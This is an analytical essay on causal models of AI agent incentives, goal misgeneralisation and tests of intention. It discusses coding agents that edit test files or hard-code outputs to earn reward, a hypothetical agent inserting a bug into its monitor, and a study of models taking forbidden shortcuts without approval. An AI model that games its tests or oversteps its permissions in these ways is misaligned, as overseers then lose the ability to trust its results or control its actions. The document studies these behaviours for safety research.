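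In 2019, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, questioned the reliability of incentive analysis because it seemed reasonable to draw a diagram with only the critic as an agent. Drawing the diagram this way is a mistake that hides the system's incentives on the state and the reward.

In the coding case, the procedure would instead give an arrow from the reward mechanism to the critic's decision rule and another from the critic's rule to the actor's, but none directly from the reward mechanism to the actor's. When the test file is writable, an accurate critic predicts 0.6 for solving the problem, 0.8 for hard-coding and 0.9 for editing, so the actor edits. Suppose altered files pass programs with probability 0.1. If the experimenter holds the critic's predictions fixed, the actor still edits. If the critic relearns, its prediction for editing falls to 0.1 and the actor switches to hard-coding.

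The actor adapts, so it is a decision-maker and the diagram needs two agents. This corrects Christiano's diagram but doesn't fully answer his objection, because the definition of a control incentive covers only one agent. Kenton and colleagues say that a version for several agents would have to capture the combined influence of the actor and critic.

They also suggest a simpler diagram in which one combined agent chooses A and has the reward R as its utility. The state and reward then lie on the chain from decision to utility, and the expected control incentives appear. But they give no argument for treating two agents as one.

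Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) prove this in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They call a simple model a valid abstraction of a detailed one if interventions on the detailed model translate into interventions on the simple one, and both models then give the same probabilities for the variables they describe. The combined actor-critic meets this condition, and its policy is a best response with reward as the utility.

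A group cannot always be modelled accurately as a single agent. In a simulation with five countries and 1,000 citizens, Jørgensen and colleagues treated each country as one agent to predict how changes in citizens' preferences would affect its pollution. When countries chose their pollution level by median vote, the prediction error was 88.6% smaller than if they had assumed that nothing changed. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, it was 9.3% larger. A modeller who wants to draw a group of AI components as a single agent should therefore check that the simpler model predicts what the components do when conditions change.

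### When a plain diagram is reliable

Kenton and colleagues trust a plain diagram only if no mechanism in the corresponding mechanised graph, other than a decision rule, has an incoming arrow. The fitted recommender fails this condition because the mechanism for its predicted clicks responds to how users change their opinions. Christiano's diagram also fails because it treats the actor's action as a chance variable, even though the actor's mechanism responds to the critic's.

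The modeller can check a diagram by asking, for each chance and utility node, whether its function would change in response to a change elsewhere. A reward model fitted to human ratings fails the check if it appears in the diagram as a fixed function, since different raters would have produced a different model. In such cases, a missing path in the plain diagram is not good evidence that an incentive is absent. Kenton and colleagues suggest that researchers might extend the graphical rules to mechanisms that depend on one another, but leave this for future work.

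### Is the trained policy an agent?

Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, a system that has finished learning may not be an agent on its own. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat connected to it keeps sending the same signals, so it does not adapt and is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent.

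The same is true of most reinforcement learners. A policy and the training process that produced it together form an agent, because retraining in a different environment would change the policy. A frozen policy alone usually isn't an agent, because nothing updates it when its actions begin to have different effects. Combining frozen parts usually doesn't produce an agent either. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a node in the simpler model cannot be an agent in any meaningful sense if none of the mechanisms it summarises responds to anything.

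The qualification "in any meaningful sense" is necessary because every variable trivially maximises a utility that never changes. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour responds to at least some change in the other mechanisms.

Training can also determine which part of a network counts as the decision. Ward and colleagues consider a diagram with one node for a network's internal activity and another for its behaviour. If human raters had rewarded something else, training would have produced different internal activity, but behaviour would still have followed from that activity in the same way. An arrow therefore runs from the raters' feedback policy to the mechanism of the internal activity, but not to that of the behaviour. In this diagram only the internal activity can be the decision, although most people would have picked the behaviour.

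When the diagram includes training, the utility node identifies what training optimised, which can differ from the goal the agent learned. In the sphere-following example, if the researchers had rewarded a different order of spheres while the expert bot kept to the old one, training would have taught the agent not to follow the bot. The policy responds to the reward mechanism through training, so the procedure labels the reward as the utility. Yet the trained agent followed the anti-expert even as its reward became more and more negative. Applying the procedure to the frozen policy alone does not reveal its goal either, because a policy that never adapts has no incoming arrows and therefore no utility. Its goal needs a different representation that describes how the policy behaves outside its training conditions.

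But some systems with frozen weights do adapt. MacDermott and colleagues note that people can teach language models things in the prompt. Roman Leventov, commenting on Kenton and colleagues' post, argues more generally that agents that can reflect may change their policy after a single event, and that it is therefore dangerous to assume policies change only slowly. One of the post's authors was interested in developing an account of "proper agents", which adapt by themselves instead of inheriting their agency from the process that made them.

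Suppose a coding model is told in its prompt that altered test files no longer pass, and it stops editing them. An analyst can treat this message as an observation, in which case the model is following the same policy as before but acting on new information. Or the analyst can treat it as informing the model of a change in the reward mechanism, in which case the model has adapted its policy without retraining. On the second reading, the frozen model can itself count as an agent, and the utility inferred from experiments may differ from the reward used to train it.

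## Representing distribution shift and a wrongly generalised goal

A diagram of goal misgeneralisation needs two environments and a single policy. The policy is trained in one environment and then deployed unchanged in the other, where its behaviour can reveal which goal it learned.

The researchers behind most of the causal work on incentives planned a post on misgeneralisation for their series on causal models and safe AI, but it never appeared, according to one author's comment under the preceding post. Other work still provides most of the parts needed for a causal diagram of misgeneralisation.

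### One policy in two environments

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, draw a prediction task once for training and once for testing. In the testing diagram, a black square called a regime node has an arrow into the variable that has changed, and stands for an intervention on that variable's function. With mechanism nodes, both phases fit into one graph:

1. Draw the environment, the agent's action and the reward as they are in training.
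2. Draw a second copy of all these variables for deployment.
3. Give the two actions a single shared mechanism node, the policy.
4. Draw arrows into the policy from the training mechanisms it adapts to, but none from the deployment copy.
5. Mark the shift as an intervention on an environment mechanism in the deployment copy, and keep the other mechanisms the same in both copies.

Step 4 freezes the policy. If a system keeps learning after release, the modeller also has to add arrows from the deployment mechanisms. The reward function is one of the mechanisms that stay the same. Its node in the deployment copy shows what the function would return, even if nobody computes it.

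Step 5 calls for a specific change, but data from before and after a shift may not identify it. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, give the example of a fair coin that lands heads three times in four after somebody alters it. The alteration might turn half of the tails into heads, or it might turn every tail into heads and half of the original heads into tails. Both produce the same frequencies, so the modeller needs to know something about how the change works.

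Richens and Everitt point out that interventions don't naturally represent every shift. Deployment may add variables that training lacked, or present a biased selection of cases. The two copies may then need different graphs, because changing a function in one of them is not enough.

### CoinRun

The best-known example comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), whose *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* gave the first experimental demonstrations of the problem in deep reinforcement learning agents. They used CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Touching the coin earns a reward of 10 and ends the level, and nothing else earns a reward.

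During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

In the diagram, the coin's position and the agent's action both have arrows to "gets the coin", which has an arrow to the reward. The action also has an arrow to "reaches the end", which has no arrow to the reward. In training, the agent either achieves both outcomes or neither. The distribution shift is an intervention on the mechanism that places the coin, and only this intervention lets one outcome happen without the other.

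Some invented numbers show how little the two goals differ in training. Suppose one agent always gets the coin and another always runs to the end, and that the second agent hits a displaced coin by accident 40% of the time:

| Share of levels with the coin moved | Average reward for seeking the coin | Average reward for running to the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 2% | 10 | 9.88 |
| 10% | 10 | 9.4 |
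| 100% | 10 | 4 |

When the coin never moves, the reward does not favour either agent, so the result depends on which behaviour the algorithm and the network learn more easily. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy goal instead of the intended one when the proxy relies on simpler features or provides more frequent feedback.

They also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced misgeneralisation, and doing it in more levels reduced it further. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than a policy would if the coin were invisible, so they were not completely indifferent to it.

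"Run to the end" could still mean that the agent was heading right or heading for the wall, so the researchers tested it with a wall it could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time. Its critic predicted the most reward just before the wall, and adding a coin made no clear difference to the predictions. The actor had therefore learned a different proxy from the critic that trained it. On the training levels, both could have been modelled well as a single agent whose utility was the reward. After the shift, that utility predicted neither the actor's behaviour nor the critic's values.

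An agent can learn a proxy that matches the reward only imperfectly. In another game, the agent collected keys and earned reward only for opening chests. It trained with twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. When the researchers reversed the proportions, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

### Training on the levels that separate the goals

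In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalise the question of how many training levels need to distinguish a true goal from a proxy goal. A level is a configuration of the environment. It is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, and *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return on the true goal.

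In a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*, C-distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment, and all other levels are non-distinguishing. The shift is worrying when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

Training rarely finds the best policy, so the paper allows it to stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best, with returns scaled between 0 and 1. If α is no greater than ε, at least one of these policies is optimal for the proxy in deployment and falls more than βC short on the true goal. In the table above, the agent that runs to the end loses only 0.012 on this scale when 2% of the coins move, so training with ε = 0.02 could stop there. The theorem shows that this can happen but not how likely it is, because it leaves out the biases of the learning algorithm.

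Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a different training objective. A policy's *regret* on a level is the best possible return there minus the return the policy gets. Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mixture of levels. Minimax regret training has an adversary choose the mixture on which the policy has the most regret, and looks for the policy that minimises this worst-case regret. If a policy ignores the coin, the adversary can choose levels where this loses a lot of return. A policy within ε of the best on this objective is also within ε of the best average return on any deployment mixture of the same levels. In the two-phase diagram, the policy and the mechanism that generates the training levels now influence each other, so the arrows between them form a loop.

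The experiments used three grid worlds. In the first, a mouse searched a maze for cheese that was usually in a corner. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish. The third was a version of the game with keys and chests. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and included 0% and 100% for comparison.

In the corner maze and the chest game, agents given ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels misgeneralised until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. With the dish, 1% was enough to prevent this. Designers therefore cannot assume that the 2% that worked in CoinRun will be enough elsewhere.

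Methods that approximate minimax regret usually needed fewer distinguishing levels. In the corner maze, all of them generalised correctly when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The most successful version had an adversary that could edit levels and a program that calculated the best possible return exactly. It was robust in all three environments at every share of distinguishing levels above zero.

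Designers will seldom have such a program for a task they need an agent to solve. When the same adversary used the agent's past attempts to estimate the best return, training with it did worse than ordinary training in the chest game. Agents in that game rarely got a high score by chance when chests were scarce. The adversary must also be able to find distinguishing levels. When the original mixture contained none, it could prevent misgeneralisation only if its edits could create them.

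### What a robust agent must have learned

An agent that copes with many shifts must have learned something about how its environment works, and Richens and Everitt prove a precise version of this. They consider tasks with a single decision that does not affect the environment, such as a prediction. A *local intervention* changes the value of a variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing it or adding a constant. Suppose an agent makes the best decision under every mixture of local interventions, knowing each time which mixture has occurred. Its policies then determine the causal graph and the joint probabilities of all the variables that influence its utility. The theorem holds for almost all environments, and fails only when the probabilities are finely tuned.

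The garden with the sprinkler, where it rains with probability 0.3 and the grass is always green, shows how decisions can reveal a causal model. Suppose an agent has to guess the colour of the grass without looking, and scores 1 if it is right. A researcher tells it that she will paint the grass green with probability q and otherwise switch the sprinkler off. The probability of green grass is then

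q + (1 − q) × 0.3.

The probability that the grass is green reaches one half when q is 2/7, or about 0.29, so an optimal agent guesses "brown" below that value and "green" above it. An observer who sees the guess change at 2/7 can calculate that the grass is green with probability 0.3 when the sprinkler is off. An agent that had learned that the grass is always green would guess "green" for every q, and would be right 30% of the time when q was 0.

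The proof uses the same idea, finding the mixtures of interventions at which the best decision changes and calculating the causal model's parameters from them. If the agent is not optimal but its regret never exceeds δ, its policies determine an approximate model. The error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, and the approximate graph may miss weak causal links.

This theorem does not cover CoinRun because the agent's actions change what happens next. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to such cases, including tasks with a sequence of decisions.

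We can infer very little from the theorem about which goal an agent has. The theorem assumes that the utility function is known and fixed, and it guarantees knowledge only of the variables that influence that utility. An agent that could reach the end of any level would need to know about enemies and obstacles, but it could know almost nothing about where coins are.

An accurate model also doesn't make the intended goal more likely. Richens and Everitt also show that such a model is enough to find good policies for any utility that depends on its variables. Knowing the layout of a maze is equally useful to a mouse that seeks cheese and to one that heads for the corner. The theorem could rule out a wrong goal only if we assumed that the agent had low regret on the designers' objective under all these shifts, which would mean assuming that it had not misgeneralised.

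Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the agent's instructions instead of the environment. Each instruction is a goal with up to n successive parts, in an environment that the agent observes fully. The agent's chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. The agent's policy determines P with an error of at most

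√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For example, if an agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent on goals with up to 101 parts, we can use its choices to estimate a probability whose true value is 0.5 to within 0.1. The result does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because such an agent's policy can be optimal without revealing anything about these probabilities.

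Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older kinds of inference. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model of the environment, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a model. Their method derives the model from a policy and a goal. Someone looking for an unknown learned goal can observe the policy, but can't infer the goal without the model, or use this method to extract the model without the goal.

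### Wrong goal or wrong belief?

An agent might also behave badly after a shift because it has the right goal but a mistaken model. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show how hard this makes prediction in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that an AI system maximises its expected utility according to an internal causal model, and that this model is right about the effects of the system's decisions in training. An observer sees the decisions and their outcomes, but not the model.

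Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. Its training patients had naturally varying blood pressure. The new patients take another drug that fixes their blood pressure at one value. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that agree on every probability the AI could have learned in training but disagree about these patients:

| The AI's internal model | Chance of a good outcome with A | Chance of a good outcome with B |
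|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Model 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An AI that wants healthy patients would choose B with Model 1 and A with Model 2, so an observer who knows its goal exactly still cannot tell which it will choose. From the training data, the observer can infer only that the AI expects the advantage of B over A to be between −0.4 and 0.8.

Uncertainty about the goal widens the range. Suppose the AI has learned its own notion of health, which agrees with the intended measure at least 90% of the time when that measure indicates health. The advantage of B could then be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.82. If the AI's notion need not agree with the intended measure at all, the advantage could be anywhere from −1 to 1, and the training data do not narrow that range.

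Observing the AI in several environments can narrow the range. But if the AI learns only that some mechanism has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, however much training data there is.

The CoinRun result has a similar alternative explanation. The agent might have been seeking the coin but mistakenly believed that coins are always at the end. The test with the passable wall is evidence against this, because an agent looking for a coin should turn back, or at least stop, when it finds none at the wall, but this one kept going every time. It could still have believed that the coin was further to the right, but that explanation has to be invented after the fact.

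### Giving the learned goal a node

A modeller who wants the learned goal in the diagram needs some way to fill in its node. One approach is to look for the utility function that best predicts the policy. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, do this with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a given utility U, they construct a family of model policies that range from random to optimal. Each is as random as it can be for the expected utility it achieves. For a single decision d in situation s, a model policy has the form

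π(d | s) = exp(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β E[U | d′, s]),

where the sum runs over all available decisions d′. When β is 0 the choice is random, and as β increases the policy becomes more reliably optimal. The researchers choose the model policy that best predicts the agent's behaviour. MEG is the average log probability that it gives to the agent's decisions, minus the log probability of a random guess.

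In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right and heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The best model policy gives the mouse's moves an average log probability of −0.50, while a random guess gives −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

The score can compare candidate goals if the tests are well designed. Suppose the CoinRun agent reaches a fork where the end of the level is to the right, and it goes right 90% of the time:

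| Position of the coin | MEG for reaching the end | MEG for getting the coin |
|---|---|---|
| always right, as in training | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| always left | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| left or right at random | 0.37 | 0 |

The training levels can't separate the goals. Moving the coin to the left doesn't help either, because MEG gives the same score to reliably avoiding something as to reliably seeking it. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version that would give the coin −0.37 here. Without it, the testers have to vary the coin's position independently of the end of the level.

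If the modeller has no particular utility function in mind, they can search a class of functions for the one with the highest score. Adding functions to the class can raise the highest score but never lower it, so the result depends on which functions the modeller includes. A high score also doesn't show that the agent intended the outcome, which requires a separate test.

Langosco and colleagues use a related method to distinguish a wrong goal from a loss of ability. They calculate the probability that an agent's path comes from pursuing some reward rather than from an unoptimised policy. In a small grid world, this probability was 0.9999 for an agent that went to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a single route and got lost when it started somewhere else. They accept that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

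Another approach is to read the goal from the network's internals. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) tested a simple version of this in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that many different sets of weights can implement the same goal, so there is no common pattern to find. Because the experiment used only raw weights, it is weak evidence against methods that look at a network's activity while it runs.

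The critic's output can be a misleading guide to the agent's goal, even though it assigns a value to every situation. In CoinRun, someone who relied on it would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

The remaining approach gives the policy its own causal model, containing its beliefs about the environment and its utility. Bellot and colleagues do this when they distinguish the AI's notion of health from the intended one. This approach fits the two-phase diagram most naturally because it can represent a mistaken belief and a wrong goal separately. But we may not be able to infer either from behaviour without making assumptions about the other. I would therefore use such a model to set out the competing explanations, then choose distribution shifts for which they predict different behaviour.

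### Does the goal depend on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any of these measures could find an agent's goal objectively. One can always add another condition to the description of a goal, and there is no general way to tell which description is right. For example, a mouse that goes to a piece of cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, or only cheese it can eat right away. They conclude that measuring goal-directedness shows how well a model fits a system and does not reveal a property of the system itself.

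Rajcic and Søgaard also describe cases in which measures based on behaviour give odd results. In a grid without any cheese, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random fits that goal as well as any other behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is 0 whenever an agent cannot affect the utility. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that this does not solve the problem, because 0 is also the highest score that any behaviour could get in such a grid, so a score of 0 does not show that the mouse has no interest in cheese.

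Their other concern is that real agents respond to one another. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculations soon become intractable. They suggest studying goal-directed behaviour in realistic simulations with many agents, though they accept that the existing measures can be useful if people state the assumptions.

Several descriptions of a learned goal can fit the same behaviour, but further tests can narrow the choice. "Move right" and "move to the wall" described the same behaviour until Langosco and colleagues let the agent through the wall. If two descriptions predict the same behaviour under every shift that could occur, it makes no practical difference which one is right. Tests cannot supply descriptions that nobody has thought of, so a claim about a learned goal should be comparative. For example, we can say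 that the goal of reaching the end predicts the CoinRun agent's behaviour after the shift better than the goal of getting the coin does.

### Was the reward correct?

The usual account of CoinRun assumes that the reward was correct and the agent learned the wrong lesson from it. Suppose the designers wanted the agent to get the coin, as before, but wrote a program that gives a reward of 10 for reaching the end of the level:

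| Reward program | Reward for finishing a training level | Reward for reaching the end but missing a displaced coin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for touching the coin | 10 | 0 |
| 10 for reaching the end | 10 | 10 |

Both programs give the same rewards throughout training, so the same training run would produce the same agent, and no test of that agent could reveal which program its designers had used. In the diagram, changing the reward mechanism only for situations that never occur in training has no effect on the policy.

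The label can still differ. Shah and colleagues ask whether the reward was correct in training, which it was with either program, so they class both agents' failures as goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues use the term only when the agent scores poorly on its training reward in the new environment. An agent trained with the second program gets full reward for running past the coin, so they would attribute its failure to a misspecified reward.

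The difference affects what the designers need to fix. With the first program, adding levels in which the coin moves teaches the agent to seek the coin. With the second, those levels reward it for running to the end. Minimax regret training would have the same problem, since it measures regret with the implemented reward function. It would assign no regret to an agent that ran to the end, and would penalise one that stopped for the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable on distinguishing levels, but acknowledge that in practice it may be wrong in such unusual cases.

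Designers can check a reward program by running it on unfamiliar cases, such as a level with the coin in the middle. Checking is harder when human raters provide the reward, because their judgement of such a case may depend on how long they have to think and how the designers present it.

The designers may not have decided what they want in such cases either. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. They call this misgeneralisation only if the agent was supposed to collect lines and not gems. If the designers had never considered whether shape or colour mattered, the reward function had no correct value for a yellow gem, and the agent's choice was neither a success nor a failure.

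## Testing whether an exploit was intended

Designers who find an altered test file will want to know whether the agent altered it to get reward or by accident. Finding a control incentive doesn't settle this, because control incentives concern what optimal policies could gain or lose, while an intention is the reason for the policy the agent actually follows. An agent that always tries to solve the problem has no intention of editing a writable file, even if an optimal policy would edit it. Another agent might edit the file for a reason unrelated to the incentive, such as a confused attempt to repair the tests.

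The right fix depends on why the model misbehaved. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, imagine that an AI company catches its coding agent putting a bug into the code that monitors it. The agent might be scheming, confused or mistaken, and a scheming model needs a very different fix from a confused one.

### Would another action have been just as good?

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention using an agent's utility function and its beliefs, which are probabilities over causal models. Suppose the agent chooses action a. The modeller picks a set of outcomes and an alternative action from a reference set, then works out how good the alternative would be if those outcomes were fixed at the values they would have under a. If the alternative is then at least as good as a,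 and no smaller set of outcomes would make it so, the agent intends to affect every outcome in the set.

The definition needs sets because an agent can have several reasons for one action. In one of the paper's examples, a man plants a bomb at a table where two people he wants dead will have lunch. If one of them were certain to die anyway, he would still plant the bomb to kill the other, so only guaranteeing both deaths removes his reason to plant it. The set has to be minimal, or it could include things he didn't care about.

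Intending to affect something is different from intending a particular result. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death if the operation goes wrong. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that an agent intends a particular result only if that result is possible and no other possible result is better for the agent.

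Hammond and colleagues adapt this definition to games with several agents. In their example, one robot patrols when it sees another moving quickly, which obstructs the fast robot. The patrolling robot doesn't intend the obstruction, because guaranteeing its own payoff would be enough to remove its reason for patrolling. Their model also describes the actual game and assumes that every agent knows its structure, whereas Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's describes what the agent believes. Hammond and colleagues suggest that the objective view may suit a system designer or an arbiter. However, it can credit an agent with knowledge the agent doesn't have.

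### The garage fire and the sleeping viewer

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) revises the older definition so that an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under another policy would make that policy just as good as the agent's own.

In their main example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were certain to get the insurance money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intends to collect the money. He would still want to start it if Alice's car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so the loss of the car is a side effect, even though he knew it would happen.

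The older definition handles Bob correctly but fails when the best possible result is one the agent can't influence. Ward and colleagues show this with a recommender whose viewer sometimes falls asleep with the app running. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an addictive video keeps the viewer watching for one hour, while a sleeping viewer's app records eight hours whatever the recommender shows. Eight hours is the best possible result for the recommender, so the older definition implies that it intends the eight hours and not the one hour. This is backwards, because the recommender chose the addictive video to get the one hour and had no effect on the eight.

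Ward and colleagues correct this by guaranteeing an outcome only in particular circumstances, where a circumstance is a complete setting of the model's background factors. Let π be the agent's policy and π′ an alternative from the reference set. The agent intends the outcomes in a set Y, in a set of circumstances w, if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed in w at its values under π],

and if no smaller Y or w would satisfy the inequality. Guaranteeing eight recorded hours when the viewer is asleep changes nothing, so those circumstances never belong to a minimal set.

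One theorem shows that an agent can intend an outcome only if, in its own model of the world, its decision actually caused that outcome. Another shows that intention has the same graphical rule as a control incentive, so the coding agent cannot intend to harm the designer's value.

### Did the coding agent intend to alter the tests?

Take the tasks with a writable file, in which the coding agent edits the tests, and use an honest attempt to solve the problem as the alternative. Two background factors matter here: whether an honest attempt would produce a correct program, and whether altered tests would pass. They are independent, which gives four possible circumstances:

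| Honest attempt would work | Altered tests would pass | Probability | Reward for editing | Reward for solving | Reward for solving if the file is sure to be altered in the third row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.54 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| yes | no | 0.06 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| no | yes | 0.36 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| no | no | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.96 |

Solving earns an average reward of 0.6, less than the 0.9 from editing. If the test file were guaranteed to be altered in the third row's circumstances, the average for solving would rise to 0.96, more than editing earns. The agent therefore intends to alter the test file in those circumstances.

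The row is a minimal set only because it is one indivisible circumstance in the model. Solving falls only 0.30 short of editing, so if the background factors were more detailed, part of the row would be enough, and many different parts could be. If the row consisted of many equally likely circumstances, each would belong to at least one minimal set, so the verdict would stay the same.

The broken program is a side effect. If the agent made an honest attempt but the program were guaranteed to be broken, the reward could only be lower, because intact tests never pass a broken program. The broken program also doesn't belong in a set with the altered file, since the altered file is enough by itself. The designers mind the broken program most, but it plays the same part in the agent's reasons as Alice's car does in Bob's.

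Under this definition, the agent intends the alteration in only 36% of cases, even though it edits every writable file. In the first row, for example, it doesn't intend the alteration because an honest attempt would have passed anyway. An investigator should therefore ask whether the agent ever intends the alteration, because a single run may be a case where it doesn't.

By the same calculation, the agent hard-codes deliberately when the file is read-only. An honest attempt earns 0.6. Guaranteeing a hard-coded program in cases where the attempt would fail but the hard-coded program would pass adds 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, for a total of 0.92, which exceeds the 0.8 from hard-coding. The test therefore detects both deliberate gaming and deliberate tampering, and the modeller still needs the designers' conditions to tell them apart.

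### Harm the agent knows about but doesn't want

The definition can also count an unwanted side effect as intended. Suppose the agent can use a repair tool that always produces a correct program, but a known fault in the tool overwrites the test file, which has the same effect as editing it. Using the tool gives a reward of 0.9. The fault makes the agent worse off, because a correct program would always pass the intact tests. But the altered file would raise the reward for an honest attempt from 0.6 to 0.96. Since 0.96 is greater than 0.9, the inequality holds, and the definition implies that the agent intended to damage the tests.

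A legal test gives a better answer in this case. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) takes it from Duff, who holds that people intend an effect if they would consider their action a failure without it. The agent would do better if the repair tool left the tests intact, so it doesn't intend the damage. An agent that edits the file does intend to alter it, because an edit that left the tests intact would earn no reward. Investigators would do well to ask both whether the agent would stop if the outcome were guaranteed and whether its action would fail without that outcome.

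Duff's account requires an agent to want the outcome, believe that the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. *Model-Free RL Agents* points out that these conditions don't require planning. A reinforcement learner that has simply found that editing brings reward could arguably qualify, though the paper admits this may stretch the meaning of "belief".

### Does the system change course?

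Both formal definitions need the agent's beliefs and utility, which are hard to find in a trained network. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioural version that an observer can apply without knowing the system's utility. They represent a system by the policy it would adopt after each possible change to its environment. The system behaviourally intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would lead it to adopt a different policy. As before, the sets of outcomes and circumstances must be minimal.

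The behavioural and subjective versions provably agree under two conditions. The system must maximise its expected utility after every possible change to the environment, and it must switch from its current policy to the alternative if the two become equally good.

In the coding case, designers could tell the agent that they will swap in the altered file whenever a program fails the intact tests. Solving would then earn 0.96 and editing the file would still earn 0.9, so an agent that had been editing it to get reward would stop. An agent that edited the file because it misunderstood the task would probably keep editing it.

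Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural test to the CoinRun agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. An agent trained only with coins at the end of the level kept running to the end even when a coin was directly in front of it, while an agent trained with coins in varied places changed course for the coin. Ward and colleagues conclude that only the second agent intended to get the coin. These experiments match the definition only roughly, because a coin in front of the agent makes success easy but doesn't guarantee it. Touching the coin also ends the level, so the second agent could not have gone on to the end after getting it.

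Ward and colleagues also tested the 2023 language model GPT-4 by changing its prompts. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical attention.

In another test, they told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at the fruit until the user mentioned a banana, but kept hinting if the user mentioned an apple instead. When they added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first worked towards "monkey", then changed its hints once the user had said it. This fits the definition, under which an agent intends a means if it would not work towards that means when it was already guaranteed.

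In one example, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user named the explosive and said they already knew how to make it. Its behaviour changed once the user was guaranteed to have this knowledge, so a naive reading of the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

Ward and colleagues consider two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. In that case the definition gives the wrong answer, because the new prompt changed the model's beliefs as well as guaranteeing the outcome. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have understood all along, and the new wording made it give more weight to avoiding harm. It might then have intended to instruct the user after all. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the same problem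 can affect any test where the experimenter guarantees an outcome by telling the model about it.

### Tests on newer models

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, come close to a behavioural test of intention on a larger scale. They gave ten models seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as taking cloud credits from another team without approval. They then varied the conditions, with 210 runs for each:

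| Condition | Runs in which the model used the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Forbidden and useful, official route open | 1.9% |
| Forbidden and useful, official route blocked | 17.6% |
| Permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Permitted but no longer useful | 0.5% |

When the shortcut was allowed, making it useless almost eliminated it, so the models were mostly using it for what it achieved. Telling them that the stakes were critical made no difference. Among 83 runs in which an audit confirmed a shortcut, the model had tried the official route first in 74 and had linked the shortcut to its task in 78. These results suggest that the shortcuts were deliberate. However, the study had no condition in which the shortcut was both forbidden and useless, so its cleanest comparison covers only permitted shortcuts. The study also states that its results don't reveal the models' latent goals.

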